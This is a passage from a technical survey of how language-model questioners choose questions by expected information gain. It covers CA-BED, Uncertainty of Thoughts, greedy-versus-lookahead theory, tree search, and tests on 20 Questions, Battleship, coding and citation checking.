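With yes-or-no answers, Uncertainty of Thoughts did best, and replacing entropy with set size gained only 6 points, less than the variation between runs. Switching to free-text answers improved the entropy method by 34 points. Replacing entropy with set size then added another 18 points, but the entropy method's results varied by about that much between runs.

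Chan and colleagues also tried the method on medical exam questions, where the model could ask for facts about a patient before choosing among four options. Choosing questions by set size led to more accurate answers than choosing them by entropy in internal medicine and paediatrics, and to similar accuracy in neurology. The neurology sets contained the right answer less often than intended, which the researchers attribute to having only 36 calibration cases. The method's main drawback is that it needs such cases, and a questioner learning one new user's tastes has no set of similar users with known answers.

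### How CA-BED updates a belief

CA-BED (Conversation-Aware Bayesian Experimental Design) uses the model's probabilities but limits the effect of any single wrong one. It starts with a fixed list of hypotheses, usually weighted equally. For each candidate question, it prompts the model to state how likely each answer would be under each hypothesis. It then simulates two rounds of conversation, scores the questions by how much entropy they are expected to remove, and asks the highest-scoring one.

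Before using the stated likelihoods, the program smooths them to allow for ambiguous or slightly inaccurate answers. The formula printed in the paper is

P′ = εP + (1 − ε),

where P is the stated likelihood and ε, set to 0.7, is how far the program trusts it. This formula seems to lack a normalising factor. If the model gives "yes" a likelihood of 1 and "no" a likelihood of 0, the smoothed values are 1.0 and 0.3, which add up to 1.3. Dividing the last term by the number of possible answers, K, fixes the problem:

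P′ = εP + (1 − ε)/K.

With two possible answers, the corrected formula gives likelihoods of 0.85 and 0.15. It also fits the paper's text better. Arnould and colleagues describe pulling the likelihoods toward a uniform baseline and mention a ceiling on their values, but the printed formula leaves a likelihood of 1 unchanged. Beliefs move faster with the corrected formula, because a clear answer favours one hypothesis over another by 5.7 to 1, compared with 3.3 to 1 with the printed one.

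After the real answer arrives, CA-BED applies Bayes' rule with the smoothed likelihoods. It stops when one hypothesis passes 80% probability or the questions run out. The update assumes that answers are independent once the target is known. If the questioner asks both "Does it have feathers?" and "Is it a bird?", CA-BED counts the same fact twice, which can make it overconfident.

### One ambiguous answer

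Suppose the target is the penguin, and the salmon, frog, penguin and eagle are equally likely. The questioner asks "Does it live in water?" Penguins live on land but hunt at sea, and the answerer says "yes". A program that sorts animals into two groups would probably put the penguin in the "no" group and eliminate it. If the program instead gives each animal a probability of a "yes" answer, such as 1 for the salmon, 0.8 for the frog, 0.4 for the penguin and 0 for the eagle, the penguin only drops from 25% to about 18%.

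The next table shows how the penguin's probability changes over three more questions with clear answers. The middle column keeps the two groups but smooths them to 0.85 and 0.15, and the last column smooths the graded likelihoods. Both columns use the corrected formula.

| Answer received | Hard elimination | Smoothed groups | Smoothed graded likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in water: yes | 0% | 8% | 20% |
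| Has feathers: yes | No animals left | 25% | 50% |
| Can fly: no | No animals left | 31% | 59% |
| Is a penguin: yes | No animals left | 72% | 89% |

The smoothed groups recover from the first answer, but more slowly than the graded likelihoods, which treated it as weak evidence.

### Where CA-BED's gains came from

Arnould and colleagues tested CA-BED with DeepSeek-V3.2 as both questioner and answerer. In 20 Questions, it identified 82.9% of the 111 targets, compared with 57.7% for direct prompting and 60.4% for their version of Uncertainty of Thoughts. They also used Detective Cases, a set of 100 murder mysteries in which the model can question five suspects before naming the killer. CA-BED succeeded 46.0% of the time, compared with 27.6% for direct prompting and 29.0% for Uncertainty of Thoughts, where a random guess would be right 20% of the time.

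On average, CA-BED gained 21.8 percentage points over direct prompting, and its conversations were 1.8 turns longer. An earlier workshop abstract by Arnould and colleagues reported a gain of 25% and conversations that were 10.25% shorter, so the later version's results do not support the earlier claim that CA-BED saves questions.

The researchers added a soft update to Uncertainty of Thoughts that smooths its two groups, and this helps show what produced the gain. The table gives success rates in percent, with the average number of questions in parentheses.

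| Method | Stops at | 20 Questions | Detective Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 100% | 60.4 (7.2) | 29.0 (2.7) |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 80% | 60.4 (7.2) | 29.0 (2.7) |
| Smoothed Uncertainty of Thoughts | 100% | 89.2 (19.8) | 41.0 (10.0) |
| Smoothed Uncertainty of Thoughts | 80% | 90.1 (12.8) | 33.0 (5.3) |
| CA-BED | 80% | 82.9 (12.8) | 46.0 (7.9) |

Lowering the stopping threshold by itself changed nothing, so smoothing accounts for the whole improvement in Uncertainty of Thoughts. In 20 Questions, the smoothed version did at least as well as CA-BED. Smoothing helped there because the method no longer deleted the right answer, and the model's detailed likelihoods added no measurable benefit.

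Arnould and colleagues argue that graded likelihoods do help in Detective Cases, where CA-BED beat the smoothed version by 13 points. But CA-BED also asked more questions in that comparison. When the smoothed version used all ten permitted questions, it reached 41.0%, and the remaining 5-point gap could easily be chance with 100 cases. The clearest benefit of graded likelihoods may be that CA-BED reached a similar success rate with about two fewer questions.

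The same table shows how poorly calibrated these beliefs can be. With hard elimination, Uncertainty of Thoughts typically narrowed five suspects to one in fewer than three questions. Its belief in that suspect was then 100%, but it was right in only 29% of cases. Smoothing reduced this overconfidence but didn't remove it. The smoothed version that stopped once its belief in one suspect passed 80% asked an average of 5.3 questions out of a possible ten, so at least half of its cases must have ended early. If those beliefs had been accurate, these cases alone would have given a success rate of about 42%, but the actual rate was 33%.

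In another variant, CA-BED asked multiple-choice questions. This raised its success in 20 Questions to 89.2% and cut the average game to 8.8 questions, but success in Detective Cases fell to 38.0%. The researchers found that the model struggled to write non-overlapping answer options for a murder mystery, which made its likelihoods inaccurate.

### What another model could infer from the conversations

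Arnould and colleagues also gave the finished conversations to a separate reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.2 Reasoner, and had it name the target. The reasoner solved 94.9% of Detective Cases from the direct-prompting conversations but only 43.0% from CA-BED's. In 20 Questions, it solved 94.6% and 85.6%. If CA-BED succeeds by gathering more information, the reasoner should have done best with CA-BED's conversations.

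The researchers suggest that a directly prompted model often guesses a specific answer, which makes the reasoner's job easy if the guess is confirmed. CA-BED asks more about attributes, so the reasoner has to combine many clues. This explanation is plausible for 20 Questions, where the answerer can confirm "Is it a penguin?" It explains less in Detective Cases, where the original questioner solved 27.6% of the cases and should have solved far more if a suspect's reply had plainly identified the killer.

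The conversations from direct prompting may instead have contained enough evidence, which the questioner failed to use. CA-BED was also limited to yes-or-no questions, which draw less detail from a suspect than open questions do. On this reading, CA-BED succeeded more often in Detective Cases because it kept better track of the evidence, even though it collected less.

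## Is it worth planning several questions ahead?

Uncertainty of Thoughts simulates three rounds of questions before it chooses one, and CA-BED simulates two. BED-LLM and CuriosiTree are greedy, meaning they consider only the next question. Looking further ahead multiplies the number of model calls, so it is worthwhile only where greedy selection would do much worse. Theoretical results show that this gap is limited under some conditions but can be very large under others.

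### When greedy choice comes close to the best plan

Suppose the target stays fixed, each hypothesis determines the answer to every question, and the questioner has to identify the target exactly. With yes-or-no questions, the greedy rule picks the question that divides the remaining probability most evenly. Computer scientists call this generalised binary search. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, trace its success to a form of diminishing returns. A measure of progress is adaptive submodular if the expected benefit of a question never rises as more answers come in:

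Δ(x | ψ) ≥ Δ(x | ψ′).

Here ψ is the set of answers so far, ψ′ contains those answers and possibly more, and Δ is the expected benefit of asking x at that point. Under this condition, a question with little expected benefit now cannot become valuable later, so a greedy questioner loses less by not planning ahead.

Information gain in bits lacks this property. "Does it bark?" gains 0.54 bits at the start of the animal game but 0.81 bits after a "yes" to the mammal question. Golovin and Krause therefore measure progress by how much of the original probability the answers eliminate. With eight equally likely animals, this means counting the animals eliminated. The barking question eliminates 1.75 animals on average at the start, 1.5 when four mammals remain, and 1 when only the dog and the cat remain. At each step, both measures are highest for the question with the most even split, so a proof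 about the count also applies to a questioner who maximises expected information gain (EIG).

The theorem states that generalised binary search needs, on average, at most

OPT × (ln(1/p_min) + 1)²

questions, where OPT is the average under the best possible plan and p_min is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. An earlier version of the theorem had no square, but in 2017 Nan and Saligrama pointed out a flaw in its proof. For this particular problem, Golovin and Krause cite separate proofs by Kosaraju and colleagues (1999) and Dasgupta (2004) that greedy choice stays within a constant multiple of ln(1/p_min). Finding a plan within a factor that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of hypotheses is NP-hard, according to Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*.

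The squared bound is too loose to predict the length of a real game. For the 111 targets in the Common list, the factor is about 33 and the best plan needs at least 6.8 questions on average, so the bound is more than 220 questions, even though naming the targets one by one would take at most 111. With 1,048,576 equally likely objects, the bound is about 4,400 questions, which is far fewer than a search through the whole list would take.

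The guarantee also extends to imperfect choices. If every chosen question provides at least 1/α of the benefit of the best one available, the bound grows only by a factor of α. This matters for language models, which draft a handful of candidate questions and score them using inaccurate probabilities. If each probability is between half and twice its true value, α = 4 covers the error. But no value of α is large enough if the model assigns the true hypothesis zero probability.

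Greedy choice can still gain slightly less information overall under these conditions. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) points out that a modest gain now may allow larger gains later. In the earlier example with limited follow-ups, a greedy questioner would choose the 4/4 split, even though starting with the 5/3 split removes slightly more entropy over two questions.

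### Two facts that matter only together

Greedy choice can fail badly when the target is one feature of a situation instead of the whole situation. Suppose the target is whether a hall light is on, and the light is on exactly when the upstairs and downstairs switches are in the same position. Each switch is independently equally likely to be up or down. Learning the position of one switch gains 0 bits about the light, because the other switch is still equally likely to match it or not. Learning both positions gains 1 bit. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2012) uses this structure to show that information gain does not always have diminishing returns.

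Suppose the questioner can also ask a neighbour, who can glance at the curtained window and is right 68% of the time. Asking the neighbour gains 0.1 bits, so a greedy questioner does that first. Asking about either switch alone still gains nothing afterwards, so with two questions allowed, the greedy questioner gains only 0.1 bits and is right 68% of the time. A questioner who looks two questions ahead asks about both switches and is always right.

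Looking two questions ahead is not always enough either. If the light were on whenever an odd number of ten switches were up, knowing any nine positions would reveal nothing about the light. The questioner would have to look ten questions ahead to see that asking about the first switch is useful.

Krause and Guestrin exclude such cases by requiring the answers to be independent of one another given the target. The switches violate this condition because, if the light is on, the position of one switch fixes the position of the other. When the condition holds, greedily choosing a fixed number of questions obtains at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain, even if the answers contain independent errors. This result applies to questions chosen in advance, so returns need to diminish only on average over the possible earlier answers. The barking question meets this requirement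 because its expected gain falls from 0.54 bits at the start to an average of 0.41 bits after the mammal question (0.81 if the answer was "yes" and 0 if it was "no").

A questioner could avoid the trap by treating the four combinations of switch positions as the hypotheses. Each switch question would then gain 1 bit, and greedy choice would find the answer in two questions. But a questioner who identifies the whole situation may waste questions on differences that don't matter. Golovin, Krause and Ray imagine n equally likely hypotheses, each with its own test, where the questioner only needs to know whether one particular hypothesis is true. That hypothesis's own test settles this, but generalised binary search scores all the tests equally and may run n/2 of them on average. A doctor who needed to confirm or rule out one disease out of 100 could order 50 tests on average.

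### What noisy answers do to the guarantee

Wrong answers create the same kind of waste. Suppose exactly one of the possible answers is wrong and the questioner does not know which. Golovin and colleagues replace each hypothesis with several copies, one for each possible mistake, so that every copy determines all the answers. The questioner only needs to find the right group of copies, but generalised binary search also uses questions to work out which answer was wrong. Measuring information gain over the groups does not solve the problem, because Golovin and colleagues construct cases in which the greedy questioner needs more questions than the best plan by a factor that grows at least in proportion to n/log n.

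Their alternative, EC², links every pair of hypotheses that belong to different groups and gives each link a weight equal to the product of their probabilities. An answer cuts a link when it rules out either hypothesis, and the program asks the question expected to cut the most weight. This measure does have diminishing returns. The published bound for EC² had a single logarithm, but it relied on the theorem with the flawed proof. Golovin and Krause now describe the guarantee as squared-logarithmic.

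Often no number of questions can remove all doubt. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) notes that with noisy tests, the probability of error can stay above zero even after every test. A guarantee about reaching certainty then does not apply. For such cases, Golovin and colleagues change the goal to asking questions only until further answers could not change the final decision.

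These worst cases may not be typical. Golovin and colleagues also simulated people choosing between lotteries and tried to identify which of four economic theories each one followed. When the choices were noisy, greedy information gain beat random questions. A fast approximation of EC² did better still when the theories' parameters were fixed, but information gain did slightly better when they were uncertain. With fixed parameters, choosing questions by answer entropy alone did worse than choosing at random. BED-LLM also did worse, though less severely, when Choudhury and colleagues removed the second part of its estimator.

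### Averaging the follow-ups or taking the best

A program that looks ahead needs a way to score later turns. Uncertainty of Thoughts averages the scores of the simulated follow-up questions, while CA-BED takes the highest. Arnould and colleagues argue for the highest because averaging penalizes a good plan for weak follow-ups that the questioner would never choose.

The two rules can select different first questions. Suppose a program compares "Is it a mammal?" with "Does its name have at most four letters?" Both questions split the eight animals into two groups of four. After either answer to the mammal question, the model generates one follow-up that splits the remaining four evenly and two useless ones, such as "Does it have a backbone?" After either answer to the letters question, all three follow-ups separate one animal from the other three.

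| First question | Gains of the three follow-ups (bits) | Score with the average | Score with the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it a mammal?" | 1, 0, 0 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| "Does its name have at most four letters?" | 0.81, 0.81, 0.81 | 1.81 | 1.81 |

Averaging over the follow-ups favors the question about letters, while counting only the best follow-up favors the mammal question. The mammal question is the right choice if the questioner can ask that best follow-up. But both methods draft new questions after the real answer arrives, and the good follow-up may not come up again, so the average is a reasonable estimate of how useful the new follow-ups will be.

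Taking the best follow-up also inflates a first question's score when the estimates are noisy. Suppose three follow-ups are each worth 0.5 bits, and the program's estimate of each is equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. The highest estimate is 0.7 unless all three are too low, which happens one time in eight, so the highest estimate averages 0.65. Averaging the three estimates instead would avoid this bias. If a competing first question had follow-ups that were all worth 0.6 bits and estimated exactly, the program would pass it over seven times out of eight. The bias grows with the number of candidates and occurs at every level of a deeper tree.

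Hu and colleagues compared scoring a question by its average follow-up with scoring it by its best follow-up. With GPT-4, using the best instead of the average lowered the success rate from 71.2% to 63.7% on Common, from 88.0% to 83.1% on MedDG, from 67.3% to 62.6% on FloDial and from 97.0% to 95.1% on DX. On a further set of 20 Questions targets, both rules scored 79.3%. A third rule, which multiplied the rewards along each path and followed the single best path, did worse than averaging on all five datasets. Upward bias could explain these results, since GPT-4 sometimes sorts a hypothesis into the wrong group, but Hu and colleagues did not test this. Arnould and colleagues did not compare the best follow-up with the average.

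### Experiments that change only the depth

Hu and colleagues ran Uncertainty of Thoughts with one, two and three simulated steps. They report that the method performed strongly with a single step and that success rose gradually with each further step. They stopped at three because of the cost.

Planning further ahead also helped the adapted version of Tree of Thoughts only slightly. Adding a fourth level roughly doubled the number of tokens it used but raised its average success rate in medical diagnosis only from 85.1% to 86.7%. Uncertainty of Thoughts reached 92.5% with three levels and about the same number of tokens, so the method of scoring questions mattered more here than the number of levels.

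The theory would predict the small gains from planning further ahead on these tasks. Lookahead can improve little when the target is fixed, the program treats answers as deterministic, and the prompt requires nearly even splits. Arnould and colleagues gained far more in 20 Questions by smoothing the belief update, with the lookahead fixed at two steps. A fairer test of lookahead would use tasks like the light switches, where some clues are useful only in combination.

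### Monte Carlo tree search

A program can also look ahead without building the whole tree. Chopra and Shah (2025), in *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations*, use Monte Carlo tree search, a technique known from programs that play Go and chess, which spends most of its effort on promising branches. Before each question, their program runs ten rounds of search. In each round, it picks the candidate with the highest value of

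R/N + C √(ln Nₚ / N),

where R is the total reward the candidate has collected, N is how often the search has visited it, Nₚ is how often the search has visited its parent, and C is 0.2. The first term favours candidates that have done well, and the second favours those the search has hardly tried. After ten visits to the parent, for example, a candidate that averages 1.50 over five visits scores 1.64, while one that earned 1.35 on its only visit scores 1.65 and gets the next round.

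The program starts at the chosen candidate question and follows randomly selected questions up to three levels down. The model writes new questions where none exist. The program then adds the resulting reward to the total for every question on the path. After the tenth round, it asks the candidate question with the highest expected reward, which it calculates using the sharpened reward and the averaging rule from Uncertainty of Thoughts.

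The full method adds feedback from earlier cases. The program groups cases with similar opening descriptions, and after each success it gives a bonus to the questions that led there, with larger bonuses for earlier questions. In later cases from the same group, the search visits those questions more often. The bonus can easily dominate the search because it is a share of a question's total reward rather than its average. If a question one level down has ten visits averaging 1.5, one success adds 0.2 × 15 × 0.9 = 2.7 to its score.

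Chopra and Shah tested the method with Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-4o as questioners. The next table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the three models, when the questioner had the full list of hypotheses. Feedback needs an opening description, so it does not apply to 20 Questions.

| Dataset | Uncertainty of Thoughts | Search without feedback | Search with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
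| Common | 55.0 | 66.1 | – |
| Things (200 objects) | 31.7 | 45.0 | – |
| DX | 79.8 | 81.1 | 91.3 |
| MedDG | 87.5 | 86.0 | 89.4 |
| FloDial | 53.2 | 61.7 | 63.2 |

Chopra and Shah's search did better than Uncertainty of Thoughts in 20 Questions and troubleshooting, but the reason is unclear. Switching methods changes both which branches the model expands and which questions it stores for reuse in later cases. They kept the simulation depth at three, as Hu and colleagues had, so the improvement is not evidence for looking further ahead.

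The DX results are weak evidence about planning of any kind. Chopra and Shah's prompt told the simulated patient to reveal the disease if the doctor asked about its symptoms, so a question about a cough could end the game. With GPT-4o, successful conversations under Uncertainty of Thoughts lasted only 1.2 turns on average.

Adding feedback to the search, with nothing else changed, gained 10.3 percentage points on DX, where many patients have the same disease, but only 1.5 on FloDial, where every case has a different fault. Feedback therefore seems to help mainly by recording which questions solved similar cases, and a greedy questioner could use the same record.

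## Do the gains hold beyond 20 Questions and for newer models?

Most of the experiments so far are guessing games in which a second language model answers the questions. A model also played the user in BED-LLM's film test and the patient in CuriosiTree's clinic. Other studies have used different tasks, answers from real people, or newer models. Their results mostly favour choosing questions by expected information gain (EIG), but the benefit tends to shrink when the model already asks good questions.

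### Battleship with a partner

In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2026) turned the board game Battleship into a task for two partners. The Captain faces an 8×8 grid of hidden ships and, on each turn, either fires at a square or asks a question. The Spotter sees the whole board but can answer only yes or no. The Captain has up to 15 questions and 40 shots, so must decide when to stop asking and act. For comparison, 42 people played 126 games in pairs.

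The method is a Monte Carlo one, meaning that it estimates probabilities from random samples. The program keeps a weighted sample of boards that fit the shots fired so far. A language model drafts candidate questions and translates each into a short Python program, which runs on every sampled board. The weighted share of boards that imply a "yes" is p. If the Spotter gives a wrong answer with probability ε, the score is

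EIG = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε),

where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer with the given probability of "yes". Grand and colleagues set ε to 0.1, so an even split scores 0.531 bits, the same as the mammal question with wrong answers 10% of the time. After the answer, the program makes a soft update of the boards' weights, using the same error rate.

The program uses the same sample to choose its shots. It fires at the square most likely to contain a ship, unless asking a question first would improve the next shot enough. Suppose one ship square remains and is equally likely to be A or B. A shot now would hit half the time. After the question "Is it A?", the best shot would hit 90% of the time, or 85.5% after a 5% discount for the delay, so the program asks. If A already has a probability of 90%, one answer would raise it to 98.8% and the other would make A and B equally likely. The best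 shot after asking would still hit 90% of the time on average, or 85.5% after the discount, so the program fires at A immediately.

Choosing the best of up to ten candidate questions raised the average expected information gain by as much as 0.227 bits per question, to 94.2% of the 0.531-bit maximum. People averaged 0.351 bits. The share of questions with no expected gain fell from 18.5% to 0.2% for Llama 4 Scout, a small model, and from 14.6% to 1.2% for GPT-4o.

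However, better questions alone hardly improved the two models' play. Their targeting scores, which range from 0 to 1 and reward hits and penalise misses, rose by only 0.021 to 0.026. When the program also chose the shots and decided when to ask, Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 0.367 to 0.764 and GPT-4o's from 0.450 to 0.782. GPT-5 scored 0.716 without help. Llama 4 Scout's win rate rose from 8% to 82% against people and from 0% to 67% against GPT-5. Grand and colleagues calculated win rates by comparing separate games on the same boards and counting whoever sank the ships in fewer shots as the winner.

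Fifteen models were also tested as Spotters on 931 questions that the human players had asked. People had answered 92.5% of these correctly. Letting a model reason and write a program to find the answer raised accuracy by 14.7 percentage points on average, and took GPT-4.1 from 75.2% to 90.9%. This improvement comes from reading the board more reliably, not from EIG, but wrong answers limit what a questioner can learn. Models had particular trouble with questions that depended on earlier conversation, such as "Is it longer than 3 tiles?" GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 72.8% to 60.4% on these questions, while people's barely changed.

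A test on the board game Guess Who? gave similar results. When the program chose both questions and guesses, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 61.7% to 90.0% and Llama 4 Scout's from 30.0% to 72.4%. In Battleship, though, the researchers could write code to randomly sample the boards that were still possible, so the belief about the board did not depend on a language model's probabilities. This is harder to do for a patient's illness or a person's taste in films.

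### Programs as hypotheses

A request for code often leaves details open. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga et al., 2025) treats each program that fits the request as a hypothesis and uses test cases as questions. Suppose a user wants a function that returns the two largest numbers in a list, and the model drafts four programs. For the list 5, 2, 1, all four return 5 and 2, so asking the user about it gains no information. For 3, 3, 1, two programs return 3 and 3, while the other two ignore the duplicate and return 3 and 1. Asking which result the user wants gains 1 bit.

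Deterministic answers are a reasonable assumption here, because an ordinary program always gives the same output for the same input. A Python interpreter gets the answers by running each candidate program, so the language model does not have to predict them.

Kobalczyk and colleagues tested this on 48 coding tasks from HumanEval, which has simple problems, and APPS, which has competition problems. The model could ask four questions. In one version, the user confirmed or rejected a proposed test case, and in the other, the user supplied the correct output for a given input. Choosing the question with the highest EIG from five candidates led to more accurate programs than asking the model for a single question. The advantage was smaller for more capable models, and all four models in the study are now old.

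Some of the improvement may come from catching bugs. Every program the model drafts has to pass the tests already answered, so a good test case also removes programs that are based on the right reading of the instructions but contain a mistake. GPT-4o-mini's programs were correct only about 35% of the time on APPS before it asked any questions, and Kobalczyk and colleagues note that low accuracy does not prove the instructions were ambiguous. The answers were always right because they came from the reference solution, whereas a real user would have to work out the correct output for each unusual input.

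### Recorded answers from real people

*Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) used answers that people had already given. One dataset contains responses to 1,498 political survey questions, and another contains students' answers to 938 maths problems. The target is how the same person answers other questions, rather than a name or a category, so there is no need to list hypotheses about someone's political views or mathematical ability.

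The method does require training, so Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on data from 70% of the people to predict a person's next answer from their previous ones. For someone new, the program simulates each possible answer to a candidate question and calculates how much it would reduce the uncertainty about the target answers. For instance, a question about decimals scores highly if a student's answer to it would make their other answers much easier to predict.

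In each of 10,000 trials, the program could choose from 20 questions and had to predict the answers to five others. It was more accurate than both an untrained model given random questions and a trained model given questions that resembled those five. It also outperformed both on a 20 Questions dataset whose answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its confidence closely matched its accuracy, which was not true of many untrained models.

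Those comparisons change both the training and the choice of questions, so Wang and colleagues also compared EIG with random selection using the same trained model. EIG did better, especially for answers that fewer than 30% of people gave. If nearly everyone solves a problem, the population average already predicts most students well, and questions matter mainly for finding the few who cannot solve it. Simulating several questions ahead with the same trained model did better still in every group. This is more direct evidence for lookahead than the 20 Questions experiments.

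### What the 858 games show

*GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) measured the information gain of questions a model had already asked, instead of using it to choose them. The model had 50 turns to identify a household object and could ask open questions such as "What is it made of?" The study ran one game for each of 858 objects under every condition. A rise of one standard deviation in information gain was associated with 43% shorter games. For a second measure, based on a database of common-sense facts, the figure was 19%.

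A correlation like this can show that a measure tracks efficient play, but not that choosing questions by it would shorten games. If every object took 10 bits to identify, a five-question game would average 2 bits per question and a ten-question game 1 bit, whatever made one game shorter than the other. The same pattern could appear because some objects were easier to guess.

The main measure also differs from EIG. A second model reads each answer, lists concepts it supports, such as "metal" or "round", and gives each a score. The program then measures how much the probabilities of these concepts have changed. Under the published formula, a concept's first appearance produces a very large change because its earlier probability was almost zero. Suppose the first answer supports metal, steel and aluminium, with the scores in the paper's example. A second answer that adds "round" with a score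 of 0.8 would count about 180 times as much as one that only confirms "metal". The measure therefore mostly rewards new topics, and long games may score lower simply because there are fewer new topics left to raise.

Hutson and colleagues also changed the questions, which is better evidence of cause and effect. When they stopped Llama 3.3 70B from asking the same type of question twice in a row, its success rate rose from 39.4% to 80.0%. When they required open questions, except for final guesses, it rose to 97.4%. GPT-4o improved from 64.1% to 98.5% with open questions. These experiments show that the kind of question strongly affects success, but they do not test choosing questions by calculated information gain. They also suggest that yes-or-no questions, which many EIG methods require, can yield much less information than open ones.

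### Information gain judged in words

A model can also plan its search in words, without calculating probabilities. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, built such a system to find false citations in legal documents. It keeps its beliefs in a written record that marks each citation, quotation and legal claim as correct, false or pending. The model reads the record, chooses a search or another action, and updates the record with the result. The researchers base this loop on Bayesian experimental design.

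On 390 test excerpts, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors with this system, compared with 58.2% when it judged the text unaided. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of its warnings that were right, rose from 45.2 to 55.0. But the system also gave the model legal databases, web search, a written memory and up to 30 steps, so these results don't show that the instruction to look for information caused the improvement. Two weaker models had lower F1 scores with the system than without it.

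Claude Code, a commercial coding agent running Opus 4.8, scored 68.8 with its own tools and no such belief record. Both the model and the method differ in that comparison, so it does not answer the question either.

The search logs give some evidence of how well GPT-5 judged information gain in words, without calculating it. GPT-5 looked up the same citation more than once in 39.7% of excerpts, usually after the first search had found nothing. Repeating an identical database search should have an expected gain close to zero, so a method that calculated EIG would normally rank it last.

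### Do stronger models still need the calculation?

Arnould and colleagues repeated the CA-BED experiment on 20 Questions with two more recent small models. GPT-5.4-nano identified 28.8% of the targets with direct prompting and 82.0% with CA-BED. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 61.3% to 82.9%. The confidence intervals do not overlap in either case, and both models asked an average of 2.8 more questions per game with CA-BED. Gemini gained less because it started higher. With direct prompting, its top three guesses already included the target 86.5% of the time, so much of its difficulty was in choosing the right one.

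GPT-5 had still less to gain in Battleship. Choosing among several sampled questions by EIG made its questions more informative, but using the program to choose questions or shots did not significantly improve its play. Grand and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may already have its own effective strategy. They did not test GPT-5 with the full method because of the cost.

Leading models still make serious mistakes when they ask questions unaided. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) tested six of them in September 2026. In each game, one copy of the model saw between 4 and 1,024 paragraphs and had to identify the target paragraph using the smallest number of yes-or-no questions that could suffice, such as ten for 1,024 paragraphs. Another copy saw only the target and answered the questions. Each model played 68 games.

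| Model | Games won | "Yes" answers to the first question | Entropy of that answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 82% | 49% | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81% | 41% | 0.98 |
| Grok 4.6 | 75% | 34% | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 49% | 1.00 |
| GLM-5.3 | 66% | 44% | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41% | 22% | 0.76 |

The differences among the top five are mostly too small to rank them. Their combined success rate fell from 95% with 4 paragraphs to 55% with 1,024, and each additional question multiplied it by about 0.93. The rules allow no spare questions, so one wrong answer usually loses the game without the questioner noticing.

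Roughly half of all losses involved a wrong answer. In most of the rest, the questions did not separate the target from the paragraph the model finally chose. Opus 5's low entropy may partly reflect wrong answers, because it often replied "no" when the paragraph's first sentence supported "yes". Among the other five models, failures to separate the target were more common than wrong answers. Calculating EIG might reduce these failures by finding questions that split the paragraphs more evenly. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 achieved even splits partly by asking about the first letter of the title, the kind of question Cui and colleagues considered unsuitable for real users.

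Stronger models also stop asking too soon. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash problems with a known number of missing facts. In logic problems that required two facts, the models underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model identified the right pair more than 40% of the time, although the models could solve the problems once they had the facts. Some of these problems may resemble the two light switches, where either fact is useless without the other, and a greedy EIG score would not necessarily help with those.

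In a 20 Questions test, Huang and colleagues found that models could ask questions with similar expected information gain (EIG) but differ considerably in accuracy. When they gave different models the same finished conversations, the stronger models identified the target more often. This matches the Battleship result for Llama 4 Scout. The model asked much better questions with EIG, but it made little use of the answers until a program updated its belief and chose its shots.

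Models may struggle most after they have asked the obvious questions. In *AFFORDANCE20Q* (2026), they had to work out what an object could be used for by asking about its physical properties. Their questions were informative for about five turns, though much less so than the best available questions, and then yielded almost no information. Asking more questions did not improve their success.

A capable model can sometimes do without clarifying questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compared direct answers with several methods that first ask what an ambiguous question means. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better by answering directly, provided it could reason for longer. It wrote long answers that covered several possible meanings, and the grading did not penalise length. This could work for a factual question, but not when someone must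 choose one option, as when a doctor decides which of several possible diseases to treat.

### What simulated answerers leave out

People misremember, misread questions and get tired. The Battleship study gives a rough measure of how often they make mistakes, since people answered 92.5% of questions correctly even with the board in front of them. If errors were independent, someone with that accuracy would answer 20 questions without a mistake only 21% of the time. The 92.5% excludes questions whose correct answer the researchers could not agree on, so it leaves out some of the ambiguity of ordinary conversation.

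A method can allow for wrong answers, but it needs an accurate estimate of how common they are. Suppose the program's error rate is set to 10% when the true rate is 25%. If every question is equally error-prone, the ranking of yes-or-no questions does not change, but the program's probabilities become too extreme. Three answers that all favour one hypothesis over another would give odds of 729 to 1 instead of 27 to 1. Grand and colleagues list their fixed error rate as a limitation and suggest estimating the reliability of each answerer.

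Human errors are also unlikely to be independent. A patient who misremembers when a pain began may give the same wrong date each time, which will look like confirmation. Other patients may not know when it began. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that people can answer incorrectly or say "I don't know", but they leave both out of their calculation.

The recorded answers in Wang and colleagues' study have a clear advantage over simulated answers because they include real mistakes and inconsistencies. But the people who gave them answered fixed questions before the program existed, so they never had to interpret a question that a model had just written or respond to a sequence that changed with their answers. The 42 Battleship players held live conversations, but only with one another.

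Huang and colleagues compared their model answerer with human annotators. This comparison checks whether the model's answers are correct, but not whether a real user would give the same answers after a long conversation. They also found that later questions more often lacked a clear yes or no answer because the remaining possibilities were so similar, which means a user would face the hardest questions when already tired.

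## What does the calculation cost, and can training replace it?

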